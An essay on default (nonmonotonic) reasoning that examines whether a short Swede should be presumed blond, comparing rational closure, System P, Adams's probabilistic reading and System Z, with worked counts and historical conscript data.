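# Should a Short Swede Be Presumed Blond? Majority Traits and Exceptional Subgroups in Default Reasoning

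## The question about Jon the short Swede

Default reasoning uses rules that normally hold but allow exceptions, such as "birds fly" or "Swedes are blond". Logicians and computer scientists have studied it intensively since about 1980, and much of their discussion concerns a few small examples. In one of these, from *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992), Lehmann and Magidor suppose that most Swedes are blond and tall. They are about to meet Jon, a short Swede. Should they expect him to be blond?

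Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor got the case from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in a personal communication, and thought that it "probably goes back to A. Baker". They cite no paper by Baker. Andrew Baker, who published on default reasoning in those years, is a plausible candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Defeasible Reasoning* mention his 1988 solution to a puzzle about actions and their effects, but do not connect him with Swedes. Pearl and his colleagues were already using Swedes in examples. A footnote in Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl's *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1990) uses the rules "typically, Swedes are civilized" and "typically, Swedes are blond" to illustrate a point about redundant rules, but does not mention short Swedes. *Defeasible inheritance systems and reactive diagrams* (2008) reverses the case in its "dark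 Swedes' problem", the question of whether one should still presume a dark-haired Swede to be tall.

Lehmann and Magidor ask what, if anything, it is sensible to conclude about Jon's hair for someone who has accepted a rule about hair and a rule about height, and who knows that Jon is Swedish and short. What a smart person with all the relevant information should expect depends on the "sociobiology of the Swedish population", so they set that question aside and consider someone without that information. They also do not ask what people in fact conclude, which they say they do not know.

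### Defaults and knowledge bases

A default is a rule of the form "if A, then normally B". Delgrande's *What's in a Default?* describes defaults as weak conditionals, used mainly to ascribe properties to individuals. Its examples include "adults are employed" and "snow is white". People who accept these defaults still know that some adults are retired and that snow can get dirty.

With S for Swedish, B for blond and T for tall, the two Swedish defaults are S |~ B and S |~ T. The sign |~ links what a reasoner knows to what the reasoner may provisionally conclude. Lehmann and Magidor explain that if the left-hand side represents the reasoner's information about the true state of the world, the reasoner will jump to the conclusion on the right. In English, S |~ B can be read as "most Swedes are blond", "Swedes are normally blond" or "the prototypical Swede is blond". Delgrande lists five such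 readings of "birds fly" and argues that they are not equivalent.

The 1992 wording, "Most Swedes are blond and tall", is literally one statement about people who have both traits. When Lehmann returned to the case three years later, he split it into two separate defaults. The split matters statistically because most Swedes can have each trait without most having both. If 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent are tall, as few as 20 per cent may be both.

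Further information can cancel a conclusion drawn by default. Deductive logic, by contrast, is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set. The study of reasoning with defaults is therefore called nonmonotonic reasoning. If we hear that an animal is a bird, we conclude that it flies. If we then learn that it is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion but keep the rule that birds fly, because the rule always allowed for exceptions. Similarly, if we know only that Jon is Swedish, we conclude by default that he is tall and that he is blond. When we learn that he is short, we have to give up the conclusion about his height. The open question is whether we also have to give up the conclusion about his hair.

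A conditional knowledge base is the set of defaults that a reasoner has explicitly accepted. Jon's example has two. Nobody could write down every default they would be willing to use, so Lehmann and Magidor ask, in the question that gives their paper its title, which further defaults a given knowledge base commits its owner to. This is hard to answer because we seldom have rules for exactly the groups we want to reason about. For example, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* (2011), the rules are that most Swedes are blond and that most Japanese have black hair, and all anyone knows about Boris is that he is either Swedish or Japanese. It seems rational to conclude that his hair is blond or black. But in default logic, which Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980, neither rule applies, because neither "Boris is a Swede" nor "Boris is Japanese" is established. The modeller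 has to add a combined rule by hand.

Jon's case has a similar gap, since there is a rule for Swedes but none for short Swedes. In the notation, the question is whether someone who holds S |~ B and S |~ T should also hold (S and not-T) |~ B.

### Two easy cases

Suppose the reasoner also accepts a third rule, that short Swedes are normally dark: (S and not-T) |~ not-B. Two rules now bear on Jon's hair, and they conflict. Practically everyone in the field then prefers the rule about the narrower group and expects Jon to be dark. Bacchus, Grove and colleagues, in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (1996), count this preference for specific information among the least controversial demands on a system of default reasoning. Lehmann, in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* (1995), calls it generally accepted.

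The standard example is Tweety the penguin. Birds normally fly, penguins normally do not, and all penguins are birds, so Tweety belongs to two groups with opposite rules. Bacchus and colleagues derive the right answer, that Tweety does not fly, from a weaker requirement. If a knowledge base has a rule for A's, and all one knows about an individual is that it is an A, then one should apply the rule. Since every penguin is a bird, "Tweety is a penguin" and "Tweety is a penguin and a bird" carry the same information. The penguin rule fits that information exactly, while the bird rule fits only part of it. In the same way, a rule about short Swedes fits exactly what one knows about Jon. Building a formal system that gives this result takes some work (Delgrande points out that in default logic the modeller must state explicitly that the penguin rule has priority), but hardly anyone disputes the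 result.

The other easy case is irrelevant information. Suppose there is no third rule, and one learns only that Jon is Swedish and owns a bicycle. Nearly everyone would ignore the bicycle and still expect him to be blond. Similar examples in the literature use yellow penguins and green birds. Bacchus and colleagues observe that most people would say a yellow penguin does not fly, because they have no reason to suspect that yellowness is relevant to flight. Inheritance means that a subgroup, or an individual about whom one knows more, keeps a trait that is normal in the larger group. Swedish cyclists, for example, inherit blondness from Swedes.

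Even here, inheritance needs a further principle, because, as Delgrande notes, the basic rules for combining defaults do not lead from "birds fly" to "green birds fly". Lehmann and Magidor defend one called rational monotonicity. Under this principle, if one would conclude B on learning A, and learning A would not lead one to expect C to be false, then one should still conclude B on learning both A and C. In Jon's case, C is that he has a bicycle. Neither of the two rules about Swedes is a reason to think that Swedes lack bicycles, so the conclusion about his hair stands. Bacchus and colleagues say that the principle is fairly strong and that not everyone accepts it, but that it accounts for some uncontroversial cases of inheritance.

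### Why shortness is neither

Jon's shortness is like the bicycle in that no rule in the knowledge base connects it with hair. There is no default about short Swedes, so the preference for specific rules does not apply. The only rule about hair supports concluding that Jon is blond, and no other rule conflicts with it. Rules do conflict in the stock example of a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican, because Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans are normally not. Neither group contains the other, so Lehmann and Magidor conclude nothing about whether he is a pacifist.

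But Swedes are normally tall, so anyone who learns that Jon is Swedish already expects him not to be short. The condition in rational monotonicity therefore fails, and the principle doesn't settle whether to presume that he is blond.

Short Swedes are an exceptional subclass, a subgroup that breaks at least one default of the larger group. Lehmann and Magidor's test for exceptionality turns every default into a strict rule, so that all Swedes are blond and all Swedes are tall. A description is exceptional if nobody could fit it under these rules. A Swede could still own a bicycle but could not be short. The test does not distinguish which default is broken, so it treats dark-haired Swedes, short Swedes and short dark-haired Swedes alike.

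Jon may be an unusual Swede in general, in which case rules about usual Swedes are no guide to him. Or he may be unusual only in height, and his hair is a separate matter. Bacchus and colleagues describe the same two possibilities for Tweety the penguin, after adding the rule that birds are warm-blooded. They write that one would surely expect a penguin to be warm-blooded, but allow that someone could argue for caution with any bird already known to be an exception.

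The penguin is a poor test case, though, because every reader already knows that penguins are warm-blooded and will favour whichever method gives that answer. Lehmann (1995) preferred meaningless letters to birds and Swedes, arguing that the reader's knowledge of the world can hamper the study of an inference's form. Jon is a fair compromise, because the example is concrete enough for readers to have intuitions about it, but few of them know whether short Swedes are blond less often than tall ones.

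### The groups Jon belongs to

The puzzle resembles an older one in probability theory, the reference class problem. Often we can judge an individual only from the statistics of a group they belong to, called the reference class. If 80 per cent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and all a doctor knows about Eric is that he has jaundice, the doctor may reasonably believe to degree 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis. But an individual belongs to many groups, and their statistics differ. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), says the problem arises when we want to assign a probability to a proposition that can be classified in various ways, and the probability can change with the classification.

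Jon belongs to the groups of Swedes, short people and short Swedes. Ideally, we would judge his hair color by the statistics for short Swedes, because that group reflects everything we know about him. But the only hair statistics available are for Swedes as a whole.

Anyone who makes predictions about individuals normally faces gaps of this kind. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) describe an insurer who wants to estimate the chance that someone named Alice will die within a year. No past customer was identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her in some respects. The death rate the insurer gets depends on which differences it ignores.

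They also discuss Alfred, who attended a rodeo at which only 10 of the 1,000 people present had paid. Ten of those present were Boy Scouts, of whom nine had paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two had paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 based on the whole crowd, 0.1 based on the scouts and 0.33 based on the Canadians, and there are no separate figures for Canadian scouts because Alfred is the only one. In fact, the figures imply that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer was both, which must be Alfred. This slip doesn't affect the general point, but it shows that figures for large groups sometimes restrict what can be true of a small group that nobody has counted. Whether the two Swedish majorities restrict the share of blonds among short Swedes depends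 on how large each majority is.

Unlike Alfred's case, which has too many figures, Jon's has only one, the share of blonds among Swedes. The question is whether that figure still applies to Jon, since he is atypical of Swedes in another respect, his height.

Three answers have defenders. Lehmann and Magidor held in 1992 that someone who has only the two rules should expect Jon's hair to be neither blond nor dark in particular. Rational closure, their method for extending a knowledge base, gives the same result. Others, including Lehmann in 1995, have built systems that treat Jon as an exception only to the rule about height, so one still expects him to be blond. A third view is that the answer depends on what the rule "Swedes are blond" means and on how height and hair colour are connected.

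## What the two majorities imply about short Swedes

Counting heads, as in Alfred's case, is enough to find out which shares of blonds among short Swedes the two majorities allow.

If 800 of 1,000 Swedes are blond and 800 are tall, then 200 are not blond and 200 are short. These may be the same 200 people, in which case every tall Swede is blond and no short Swede is. Or all 200 short Swedes may be blond, in which case 600 of the 800 tall Swedes are blond. Any number of short blonds between 0 and 200 is also possible, because if a short blond and a tall Swede who is not blond swapped hair colours, the totals would stay the same and there would be one fewer short blond.

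Let b be the share of Swedes who are blond and t the share who are tall. At most t of the population can be both blond and tall, so if b is larger than t, at least b - t must be blond and short. Short Swedes make up 1 - t of the population, so the share of blonds among them is at least (b - t)/(1 - t). If b is no larger than t, the minimum is 0. Because both traits are majority traits, there are more blonds than short Swedes, so it is possible that all short Swedes are blond.

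Gilio proves in *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* that limits of this form are exact. System P is a small set of basic rules for reasoning with defaults, which Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor set out in 1990. Gilio's limits are for one of these rules, cautious monotonicity. Under this rule, if members of a group normally have two traits, those who have one of them normally have the other. The rule applies to tall Swedes, since Swedes are normally tall, but not to short ones. The formula covers both, and for tall Swedes it gives a minimum of (b + t - 1)/t.

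| Blond (b) | Tall (t) | Least share of blonds among short Swedes | Least share of blonds among tall Swedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

If 90 per cent of Swedes are blond and 80 per cent are tall, possibly only half of short Swedes are blond. A blond majority among short Swedes is certain only if there are fewer than half as many dark Swedes as short ones. This means that the blond share b must be greater than (1 + t)/2, where t is the tall share. For t = 0.8, more than 90 per cent of Swedes must be blond.

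In the last three rows, the guarantee about the hair of short people weakens as the rule about height gets stronger. As tall Swedes become more common, short ones become rarer, so the same number of dark Swedes can make up a larger share of them. If we know only that "at least 80 per cent" of Swedes are tall, the true figure could be 95 per cent or more. In that case, even if 95 per cent of Swedes are blond, the minimum share of blonds among short Swedes is 0, compared with 0.75 when exactly 80 per cent are tall. A reasoner who has the two defaults but no figures is in no better position.

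### Where a strong majority can fail

The same counting limits the size of any subgroup without a blond majority. If a share e of all Swedes are dark, a subgroup in which at least half are dark can contain at most 2e of all Swedes, because its dark members make up no more than e. If 95 per cent of Swedes are blond, the limit is 10 per cent of the population. In the third row of the table, short Swedes are 20 per cent of the population, so most of them must be blond. In the fourth row they are exactly 10 per cent, which is just small enough to lack a blond majority.

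The result also holds for several subgroups together if they do not overlap. If we sort Swedes into bands by height, the bands without a blond majority together contain at most 10 per cent of Swedes, because pooling them gives one group in which at least half are dark. Overlapping groups without a blond majority could cover the whole country, since pairing any blond Swede with any dark Swede gives a group in which half are dark.

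This gives some support to expecting Jon to be blond. A strong majority trait can fail only in small parts of a population, so a Swede picked at random probably does not belong to a part where it fails. But we know that Jon is short, and short Swedes are a small group if the rule about height is strong.

The first and last rows of the table support the cautious side, because both majorities are large and it is still possible that no short Swede is blond. Thorn, Eichhorn and colleagues make the general point in *Qualitative Probabilistic Inference with Default Inheritance* that a trait's share in a subgroup can be 0 even if its share in the whole group is very large, as long as that share is below 1.

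This argument is too broad, because it applies to every kind of subgroup. Suppose one Swede in five owns a bicycle. If 80 per cent of Swedes are blond, the share of blonds among the cyclists can be anything from 0 to 1, just as it can among short Swedes. Yet nearly everyone, including Lehmann and Magidor, expects a Swedish cyclist to be blond. Anyone who treats Jon differently from the cyclist needs a reason other than these limits.

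Thorn and colleagues go further and argue against blocking inheritance to small subgroups. Suppose that birds usually fly, and that all we know about one class of birds, the j-birds, is that it is a small part of the whole. Birds are then usually not j-birds, which makes j-birds exceptional. But expecting a j-bird to fly is as reasonable as any inheritance inference. Similarly, about six Swedes in seven were not born on a Tuesday, so a reasoner could accept the rule that Swedes are normally not born on Tuesdays. Swedes born on Tuesdays would then be an exceptional subclass, and a reasoner who blocks all inheritance to such subclasses would draw no conclusion about their hair color.

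A defender of the cautious view can reply that a subgroup is exceptional only relative to rules someone has accepted, and that nobody would bother to accept a rule about Tuesdays. But then what one may expect about hair would depend on which true but trivial rules one happened to accept.

### Adams's reading of defaults

"Most" can mean any share above half, and bare majorities are too weak to support even the basic rules. In the earlier example of two 60 per cent majorities, as few as a third of tall Swedes may be blond, yet cautious monotonicity would let us conclude from the two defaults that tall Swedes are normally blond. The rule is justified only if defaults mean something stronger than "more than half".

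The philosopher Ernest Adams supplied such a reading in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965). He observed that "true" has no clear ordinary sense for an if-then statement whose first half turns out to be false, so he asked when someone is justified in asserting such a statement, and tied the answer to betting. A bet that "if p then q" is in force only if p is true, and one then wins if q is true and loses if q is false. Adams tentatively suggested that the bet is justified if one is much more likely to win it than to lose it, even if it is more likely to be called off than won. In other words, the probability of q given p must be close to 1.

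One of Adams's examples of a fallacy has the same form as the inference about Jon. "If Brown wins the election, Smith will retire to private life" does not imply "If Smith dies before the election and Brown wins it ..." because Smith's death removes the grounds for the first statement. Adams argued that, with certain restrictions, ordinary logic is safe for conditionals unless learning the "if" part of the conclusion would force one to withdraw a premise. Learning that Jon is a short Swede forces one to withdraw the premise that he is tall if he is a Swede. The two sides disagree about whether it should also undermine the premise about his hair, as Smith's death undermines the premise about his retirement.

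A high probability that a Swede is blond does not make it probable that a short Swede is blond, and betting shows why. Someone may be nearly certain to win a bet that a Swede is blond. But a bet that a short Swede is blond is called off if the Swede turns out to be tall, so only the few short Swedes can settle it, and they may all be Swedes who are not blond.

Adams made the idea exact in a 1975 book, also called *The Logic of Conditionals*. A set of defaults entails a further default if making the defaults in the set probable enough guarantees the further default any chosen probability short of 1. The two majorities entail "Tall Swedes are normally blond" in this sense. If 99 per cent of Swedes are blond and 99 per cent are tall, at least 98.9 per cent of tall Swedes are blond, and this minimum rises towards 100 per cent as the majorities do. The majorities do not entail "Short Swedes are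 normally blond", because the share of short Swedes who are blond can be as low as 1 - e/s, where e is the share of Swedes who are dark and s the share who are short. Bringing both majorities closer to 100 per cent makes e and s smaller but does not determine their ratio. If 999 Swedes in 1,000 are blond and 999 are tall, the one dark Swede may also be the one short Swede, in which case no short Swede is blond.

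"Short Swedes are normally dark" does not follow either, since the one short Swede may also be blond. Lehmann and Magidor showed that for any finite set of defaults that can all be highly probable together, Adams's definition and System P allow exactly the same conclusions. System P therefore does not determine Jon's hair color.

A construction in their proof yields populations in which half of the short Swedes are blond. It ranks situations by how normal they are, gives all situations of the same rank equal probability, and makes the total probability of each rank a small fixed fraction of the total for the rank before. If tall blonds are in the most normal rank and the other three combinations of height and hair colour are in the next, a fraction of 0.03 could give 1,000 tall blonds and ten Swedes of each other kind. About 98 per cent of these 1,030 people are blond and about 98 per cent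 are tall, but only ten of the 20 short ones are blond. Making the fraction smaller brings both majorities as close to 100 per cent as one likes, while the proportion of short Swedes who are blond stays at one half.

Even if nearly all Swedes are blond and nearly all are tall, it does not follow that most short Swedes are blond. Methods that give a probability for short Swedes, such as maximum entropy, have to add an assumption about how hair color and height are related.

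### Hair and height among Swedish conscripts

A survey of about 45,000 Swedish conscripts aged 21 recorded both traits in 1897 and 1898. Physicians and professors measured each man's height and sorted his hair colour into yellow, cendré (ash blond), brown, black or red, as Martin Ramström describes in a chapter of Lundborg's *The Swedish Nation in Word and Picture* (1921). Gustaf Retzius and Carl Fürst analysed the results, and a table of hair and eye colour in Retzius's *Anthropologia Suecica* (1902) covers 44,935 men.

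Weinberg (1903), a German review of *Anthropologia suecica*, reports that 23 per cent of the men had yellow hair and 52 per cent ash blond, so about 75 per cent were fair-haired. It also reports that 59.2 per cent were 170 cm or taller. If those men count as tall, the figures imply that at least about 39 per cent of the shorter men were fair-haired, which does not guarantee a majority.

Weinberg reports that hair colours in the survey appeared to be spread evenly over the different heights, which would mean that about three quarters of the shorter men were fair-haired too. Someone who knew this would have good reason to expect a short Swedish conscript of the time to be fair. However, the review gives no percentages for each height, so there could still have been a modest difference between short and tall men.

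The result is more credible because it ran against what race researchers of the period were inclined to believe. Retzius and Fürst thought that some of the short men came from foreign groups that had joined an originally Germanic population. According to Saura's (2020) history of such research, race researchers thought of Swedes as tall and fair, and of typical Sámi as short and dark. Anyone who held this now-discredited theory would have expected more dark hair among the short.

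The survey, done more than a century ago, covered only young men and has no data on the hair of the shortest. Weinberg objected that the army rejected men below 157 cm as unfit and that the survey measured only those it accepted. Nobody had counted the rejected men for the study, though Weinberg thought the conscription lists would show how many there were. The blond majority also depends on counting ash blond as blond. If only yellow hair counts, fewer than a quarter of the conscripts were blond, and the rule that Swedes are normally blond was false of them.

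## The case for expecting nothing

Lehmann and Magidor advise someone who has only the two rules about Swedes, and no conscript survey, to expect nothing about Jon's hair. Rational closure, their method for extending a knowledge base, yields the same conclusion after a short calculation. They also argue separately that the advice is sound, because of how one corrects mistakes.

### What System P leaves open

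The method builds on System P, a set of six rules. According to *A reconstruction of multipreference closure* (Giordano and Gliozzi, 2019), researchers have widely accepted these rules as the "conservative core" of default reasoning. The rules apply to Swedes as follows.

- Reflexivity: Swedes are normally Swedish.
- Left logical equivalence: whatever is normal for Swedes is normal under any logically equivalent description of them.
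- Right weakening: if Swedes are normally blond, they are normally blond or red-haired.
- And: if Swedes are normally blond and normally tall, they are normally both.
- Or: if Swedes are normally blond and Danes are normally blond, then people who are Swedish or Danish are normally blond.
- Cautious monotonicity: if Swedes are normally blond and normally tall, then tall Swedes are normally blond.

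These rules are already enough to reach a conclusion about Boris, who is either Swedish or Japanese, that can't be derived in Reiter's default logic. Swedes normally have blond hair, so by right weakening they normally have blond or black hair. The Japanese normally have black hair, so the same holds for them. By the Or rule, Boris presumably has blond or black hair.

None of the six, however, lets us add an arbitrary fact about a person and keep the old conclusion. Nothing in the knowledge base connects handedness with hair, yet "left-handed Swedes are normally blond" does not follow. The following counterexample is adapted from Booth and Paris, *A note on the rational closure of knowledge bases* (1998). Suppose there are only two kinds of Swede. The more normal kind is tall, blond and right-handed, and the less normal kind is tall, dark and left-handed. "Swedes are normally blond" and "Swedes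 are normally tall" both hold, because a default concerns only the most normal people who fit its description. But the only left-handed Swedes are dark. System P yields a default only if it holds in every arrangement that satisfies the knowledge base, so this one arrangement blocks the conclusion.

Lehmann and Magidor call this gap "particularly annoying". They think it is sensible to assume that a trait has no influence if we have no information about its influence. System P cannot justify their advice about Jon. Someone using only its six rules would also have no expectation about the hair color of a left-handed Swede or a Swede with a bicycle.

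### Why they add rational monotonicity

The remedy is rational monotonicity, the principle that one should keep a conclusion after learning any fact one did not already expect to be false. Someone who accepts that Swedes are normally blond, but not that they are normally right-handed, must still expect a left-handed Swede to be blond. Lehmann and Magidor favor the principle mainly because nobody has to take back a conclusion unless they learn something surprising. They approve of Ken Satoh's term for this kind of reasoning, "lazy".

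They also support the principle with models that use infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. In these models a default holds if its exceptions make up an infinitesimal share of the group. So if Swedes are normally blond, dark people are an infinitesimal share of Swedes. If a tenth of Swedes are left-handed, the share of dark people among them is at most ten times the share among all Swedes, and ten times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal. Left-handed Swedes are therefore normally blond too. The argument fails only for a subgroup that is itself an infinitesimal share of Swedes, and Swedes normally do not belong to such a subgroup. The defaults in these models always obey rational monotonicity. Conversely, any set of defaults that obeys System P and rational monotonicity comes from such a model, provided the language has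 at most countably many sentences.

The philosopher John Pollock objected to the principle's counterpart in the logic of conditionals, mainly for subjunctive conditionals ("if it had rained..."). Lehmann and Magidor think his objections do not apply to defaults, though they recommend reading them. Some later work uses a weaker principle, disjunctive rationality, which says that if people who are Swedish or Danish are normally blond, then Swedes are normally blond or Danes are. In *On the disjunctive rational closure of a conditional knowledge base* (2025), Booth and Varzinczak develop a closure named after this principle, to determine which defaults follow from a knowledge base.

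We cannot work out what to expect of the left-handed Swede from rational monotonicity alone, because what the principle requires depends on which defaults a person does not accept. Anyone who accepts "Swedes are normally blond" and obeys the principle must also accept either "Swedes are normally right-handed" or "left-handed Swedes are normally blond". But one person may accept only the first, and another only the second. Lehmann and Magidor proved that the defaults shared by all rational reasoners with a given knowledge base are exactly those that System P gives. Booth and Paris find this "rather frustrating", because we know that the person holds further beliefs but cannot tell which.

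One must therefore choose one of the many sets of defaults that obey the principle. Lehmann and Magidor choose by imagining a dispute between two people who have extended the same knowledge base differently. Each may object that the other has accepted a default that the shared base does not support. The objection fails if the objector has also accepted an unsupported default about a more usual situation. Rational closure is the extension that wins this dispute against every other.

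Booth and Paris reach the same choice by ranking kinds of people from most to least normal, giving each kind the most normal rank that the knowledge base permits. They justify this by assuming that our informant has told us essentially everything they know about the subject, as the builders of an expert system might assume after questioning an expert at length. We therefore treat left-handed Swedes as unusual only if some rule gives us a reason to. More generally, Booth and Paris prove that if a trait appears in neither the knowledge base nor the description of a person, learning that the person has it makes us withdraw none of our conclusions about them.

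### The calculation for Jon

Lehmann and Magidor give an algorithm for deciding whether a default "if A, then normally C" belongs to the rational closure. It first treats all the rules as strict. If nobody could fit A under those rules, A is exceptional, so the algorithm discards every rule whose own "if" part somebody could fit and tests A again under the rules that remain. It repeats this until somebody could fit A. The default belongs to the closure if nobody could then fit A without having C. For n rules, the algorithm takes at most on the order of n² consistency checks.

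The procedure takes only one round for left-handed Swedes. If all Swedes are blond and tall, some can still be left-handed, but they must also be blond. So "left-handed Swedes are normally blond" belongs to the closure.

For Jon, A is "Swedish and short". If all Swedes are tall, nobody fits this description, so it is exceptional. Both rules have "Swedish" as their "if" part, which a tall blond Swede fits, so the algorithm discards both. With no rules left, there can be short Swedes, and they can be dark or blond. The closure therefore contains neither "short Swedes are normally blond" nor "short Swedes are normally dark", and we can conclude about Jon only what follows logically from his being Swedish and short.

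The algorithm sorts rules by their "if" parts, so it drops the hair rule along with the height rule, even though Jon breaks only the height rule. If the knowledge base also contains the rule that short Swedes are normally dark, the algorithm keeps that rule because its "if" part is exceptional. The rule excludes a short blond Swede, so one expects Jon to be dark, as nearly everyone thinks one should.

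Judea Pearl's System Z gives the same answers using ranks. A kind of person has rank 0 if it breaks no rule, rank 1 if the most specific rule it breaks is about Swedes in general, and rank 2 if that rule is about short Swedes. To decide whether to expect a trait in someone, one compares the lowest rank among people of that description who have the trait with the lowest rank among those who lack it, and expects whichever is lower. The table gives the ranks for three knowledge bases.

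| Kind of Swede | Hair rule only | Hair and height rules | Both, plus "short Swedes are normally blond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall and blond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tall and dark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short and blond | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short and dark | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under the hair and height rules, short blond Swedes and short dark Swedes tie at rank 1, so one has no expectation about a short Swede's hair colour. A short dark Swede breaks both rules and a short blond Swede breaks only the height rule, but the number of broken rules does not affect the rank. The earlier population of 1,030 Swedes, in which half of the short ones were blond, follows this ranking.

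With the hair rule alone, short blond Swedes have rank 0 and short dark ones rank 1, so there is no tie and one expects Jon to be blond. Jon's shortness does not block this inference unless one also accepts that Swedes are normally tall.

This has an odd consequence. Suppose Anna and Karl both accept that Swedes are blond. Anna has no opinion about how tall Swedes are, and Karl knows that they are tall. When they hear about Jon, a short Swede, Anna expects him to be blond and Karl has no expectation about his hair, even though the only difference between them is that Karl knows more about height.

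The infinitesimal models offer a defence. Karl knows that short Swedes are so rare that they could all be dark-haired without making dark hair common among Swedes, while Anna has no reason to think this. This is a real difference between them, but it shows only that short Swedes could lack the trait, which is not evidence that they do.

Lehmann and Magidor prove that rules about unexceptional groups never help to derive a System P conclusion about an exceptional one. Rational closure adds many conclusions about ordinary subgroups, such as left-handed Swedes, but it preserves this separation. In their words, "no information about normal cases may be relevant to abnormal cases". They find it an intriguing question whether people reason this way.

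### The correction argument

To judge whether the calculated result is sensible, Lehmann and Magidor consider what happens when the reasoner later learns the truth about short Swedes. The calculation alone cannot justify its result, and they do not appeal to what people would say about Jon. Even if we knew that, they write, it is not clear that AI systems should respond in the same way, since people are notoriously bad with statistical information.

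They assume that a knowledge base contains only positive assertions, which are rules of the form "if A, then normally B". The reasoner might discover that most short Swedes are blond, that most are dark-haired, or that about half are blond.

Suppose the reasoner expects nothing about a short Swede's hair color. If most short Swedes turn out to be blond, the reasoner adds the rule "short Swedes are normally blond". If most turn out to be dark-haired, the reasoner adds "short Swedes are normally dark-haired". If half are blond, the reasoner changes nothing, because having no expectation was right.

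Now suppose the reasoner uses a method that infers from the two original rules that Jon is blond. If most short Swedes are blond, nothing needs to change. If most are dark, adding "short Swedes are normally dark" overrides the inference, because the more specific rule takes precedence. But if half are blond, the reasoner should have no expectation about Jon's hair color, and neither adding that rule nor adding its opposite gives this result. "Short Swedes are normally dark" is false and would make the reasoner expect dark hair. "Short Swedes are normally blond" is also false and would reinforce the mistaken inference.

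A reasoner who starts with no expectation can therefore represent all three discoveries, while one who starts by expecting blond hair can represent only two. Lehmann and Magidor claim this gives them "very solid ground" for saying that, in their framework, expecting nothing is the only sensible way to handle the case.

Lehmann and Magidor take the same attitude to other examples. Suppose Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and rich people are normally Republicans. A rich Quaker who is not a Republican is an exception to the rule about rich people, so rational closure gives no conclusion about whether this person is a pacifist, even though the one thing that might count against it, being a Republican, is absent. Lehmann and Magidor admit that this is debatable. They solve the problem by adding the rule that rich Quakers who are not Republicans are normally pacifists,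 and they point out that this does not change their other conclusions about the example.

The argument is about maintaining a knowledge base and has no bearing on how likely Jon is to be blond. It would be just as strong if nearly every exceptional subgroup shared the traits of its larger group. It gives little guidance to someone who is about to meet Jon at the station and has no rules to maintain.

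Having no expectation also has a drawback, which the argument leaves out. The reasoner can add "short Swedes are normally blond" only after learning about the hair of short Swedes, and Jon's case is difficult because the reasoner doesn't have that information. Without it, the reasoner goes without an expectation that may well be right. Other things being equal, an error the reasoner cannot correct is worse than a correctable one, but it also matters how often each happens.

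### Denying a rule

The only reason a reasoner who wrongly expects blond hair cannot correct the mistake is that the knowledge base cannot include the statement "it is not the case that short Swedes are normally blond". This negative assertion differs from saying that short Swedes are normally dark. If half of them are blond, the negative assertion is true and the rule about dark hair is false.

Booth and Paris allowed such statements. They argued that anyone who can believe a rule can also believe that the rule does not hold, so a realistic knowledge base should include both kinds of belief. Rational monotonicity itself refers to rules that a person does not accept. Booth and Paris proved that if the language has finitely many basic sentences, every consistent knowledge base with positive and negative assertions has a rational closure, and they adapted the 1992 algorithm to compute it. They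 did not allow statements such as "either Swedes are normally blond or Danes are", which they thought an unnatural form for a person's knowledge.

Once a reasoner can make negative assertions, the correction argument no longer favors expecting nothing over expecting blond hair. A reasoner who expected Jon to be blond, and who learns that only half of short Swedes are, can add that short Swedes are not normally blond. Any method that respects what the reasoner has explicitly accepted must then drop the expectation. A single added statement is therefore enough to correct a mistake from either starting point, and the choice between them would depend on which needs correcting less often.

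This does not refute Lehmann and Magidor, who limited their claim to knowledge bases with only positive assertions, but it raises the question of why one would accept that limit. They defend a simple language in general. Other systems of the time needed an expert to write rules that would interact properly, and Lehmann and Magidor regarded the poverty of their language as "a great asset". But it takes no expertise to say that a rule does not hold, and doing so helps a great deal in Jon's case.

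### The left-handed Swede

Even if we keep to positive rules, the correction argument has a further difficulty, because it also applies to rational closure, which leads us to expect left-handed Swedes to be blond. Suppose only half of them are. Then "Left-handed Swedes are normally dark" is false, just as the corresponding rule about short Swedes was, so we cannot use it to withdraw the inference. If the risk of an inference we cannot withdraw is a reason to expect nothing about Jon, it seems to be a reason to expect nothing about left-handed Swedes either, and that would take us back to System P.

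The reasoner can avoid the unwanted conclusion about left-handed Swedes' hair by adding the rule "Swedes are normally not left-handed", which is true because most people are right-handed. Left-handed Swedes then become an exceptional subclass, so the algorithm discards all the rules about Swedes when it tests a description of left-handed ones.

Defenders of rational closure can therefore say that the asymmetry remains. Under their method, adding a true positive rule can remove a mistaken inheritance, because the rule makes the subgroup exceptional and exceptional subgroups inherit nothing. Adding a rule in this way does not help under a method that lets exceptional subgroups inherit, because Jon is already exceptional there and is still expected to be blond.

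But the new rule removes too much. Before adding it, the reasoner expected left-handed Swedes to be tall as well as blond. Now it expects nothing about their height either, although nobody has discovered anything about their height. To restore that expectation, the reasoner has to add the rule "left-handed Swedes are normally tall". If the knowledge base also has rules that Swedes normally speak Swedish, drink coffee and own a winter coat, the reasoner has to restore each of these for left-handers too.

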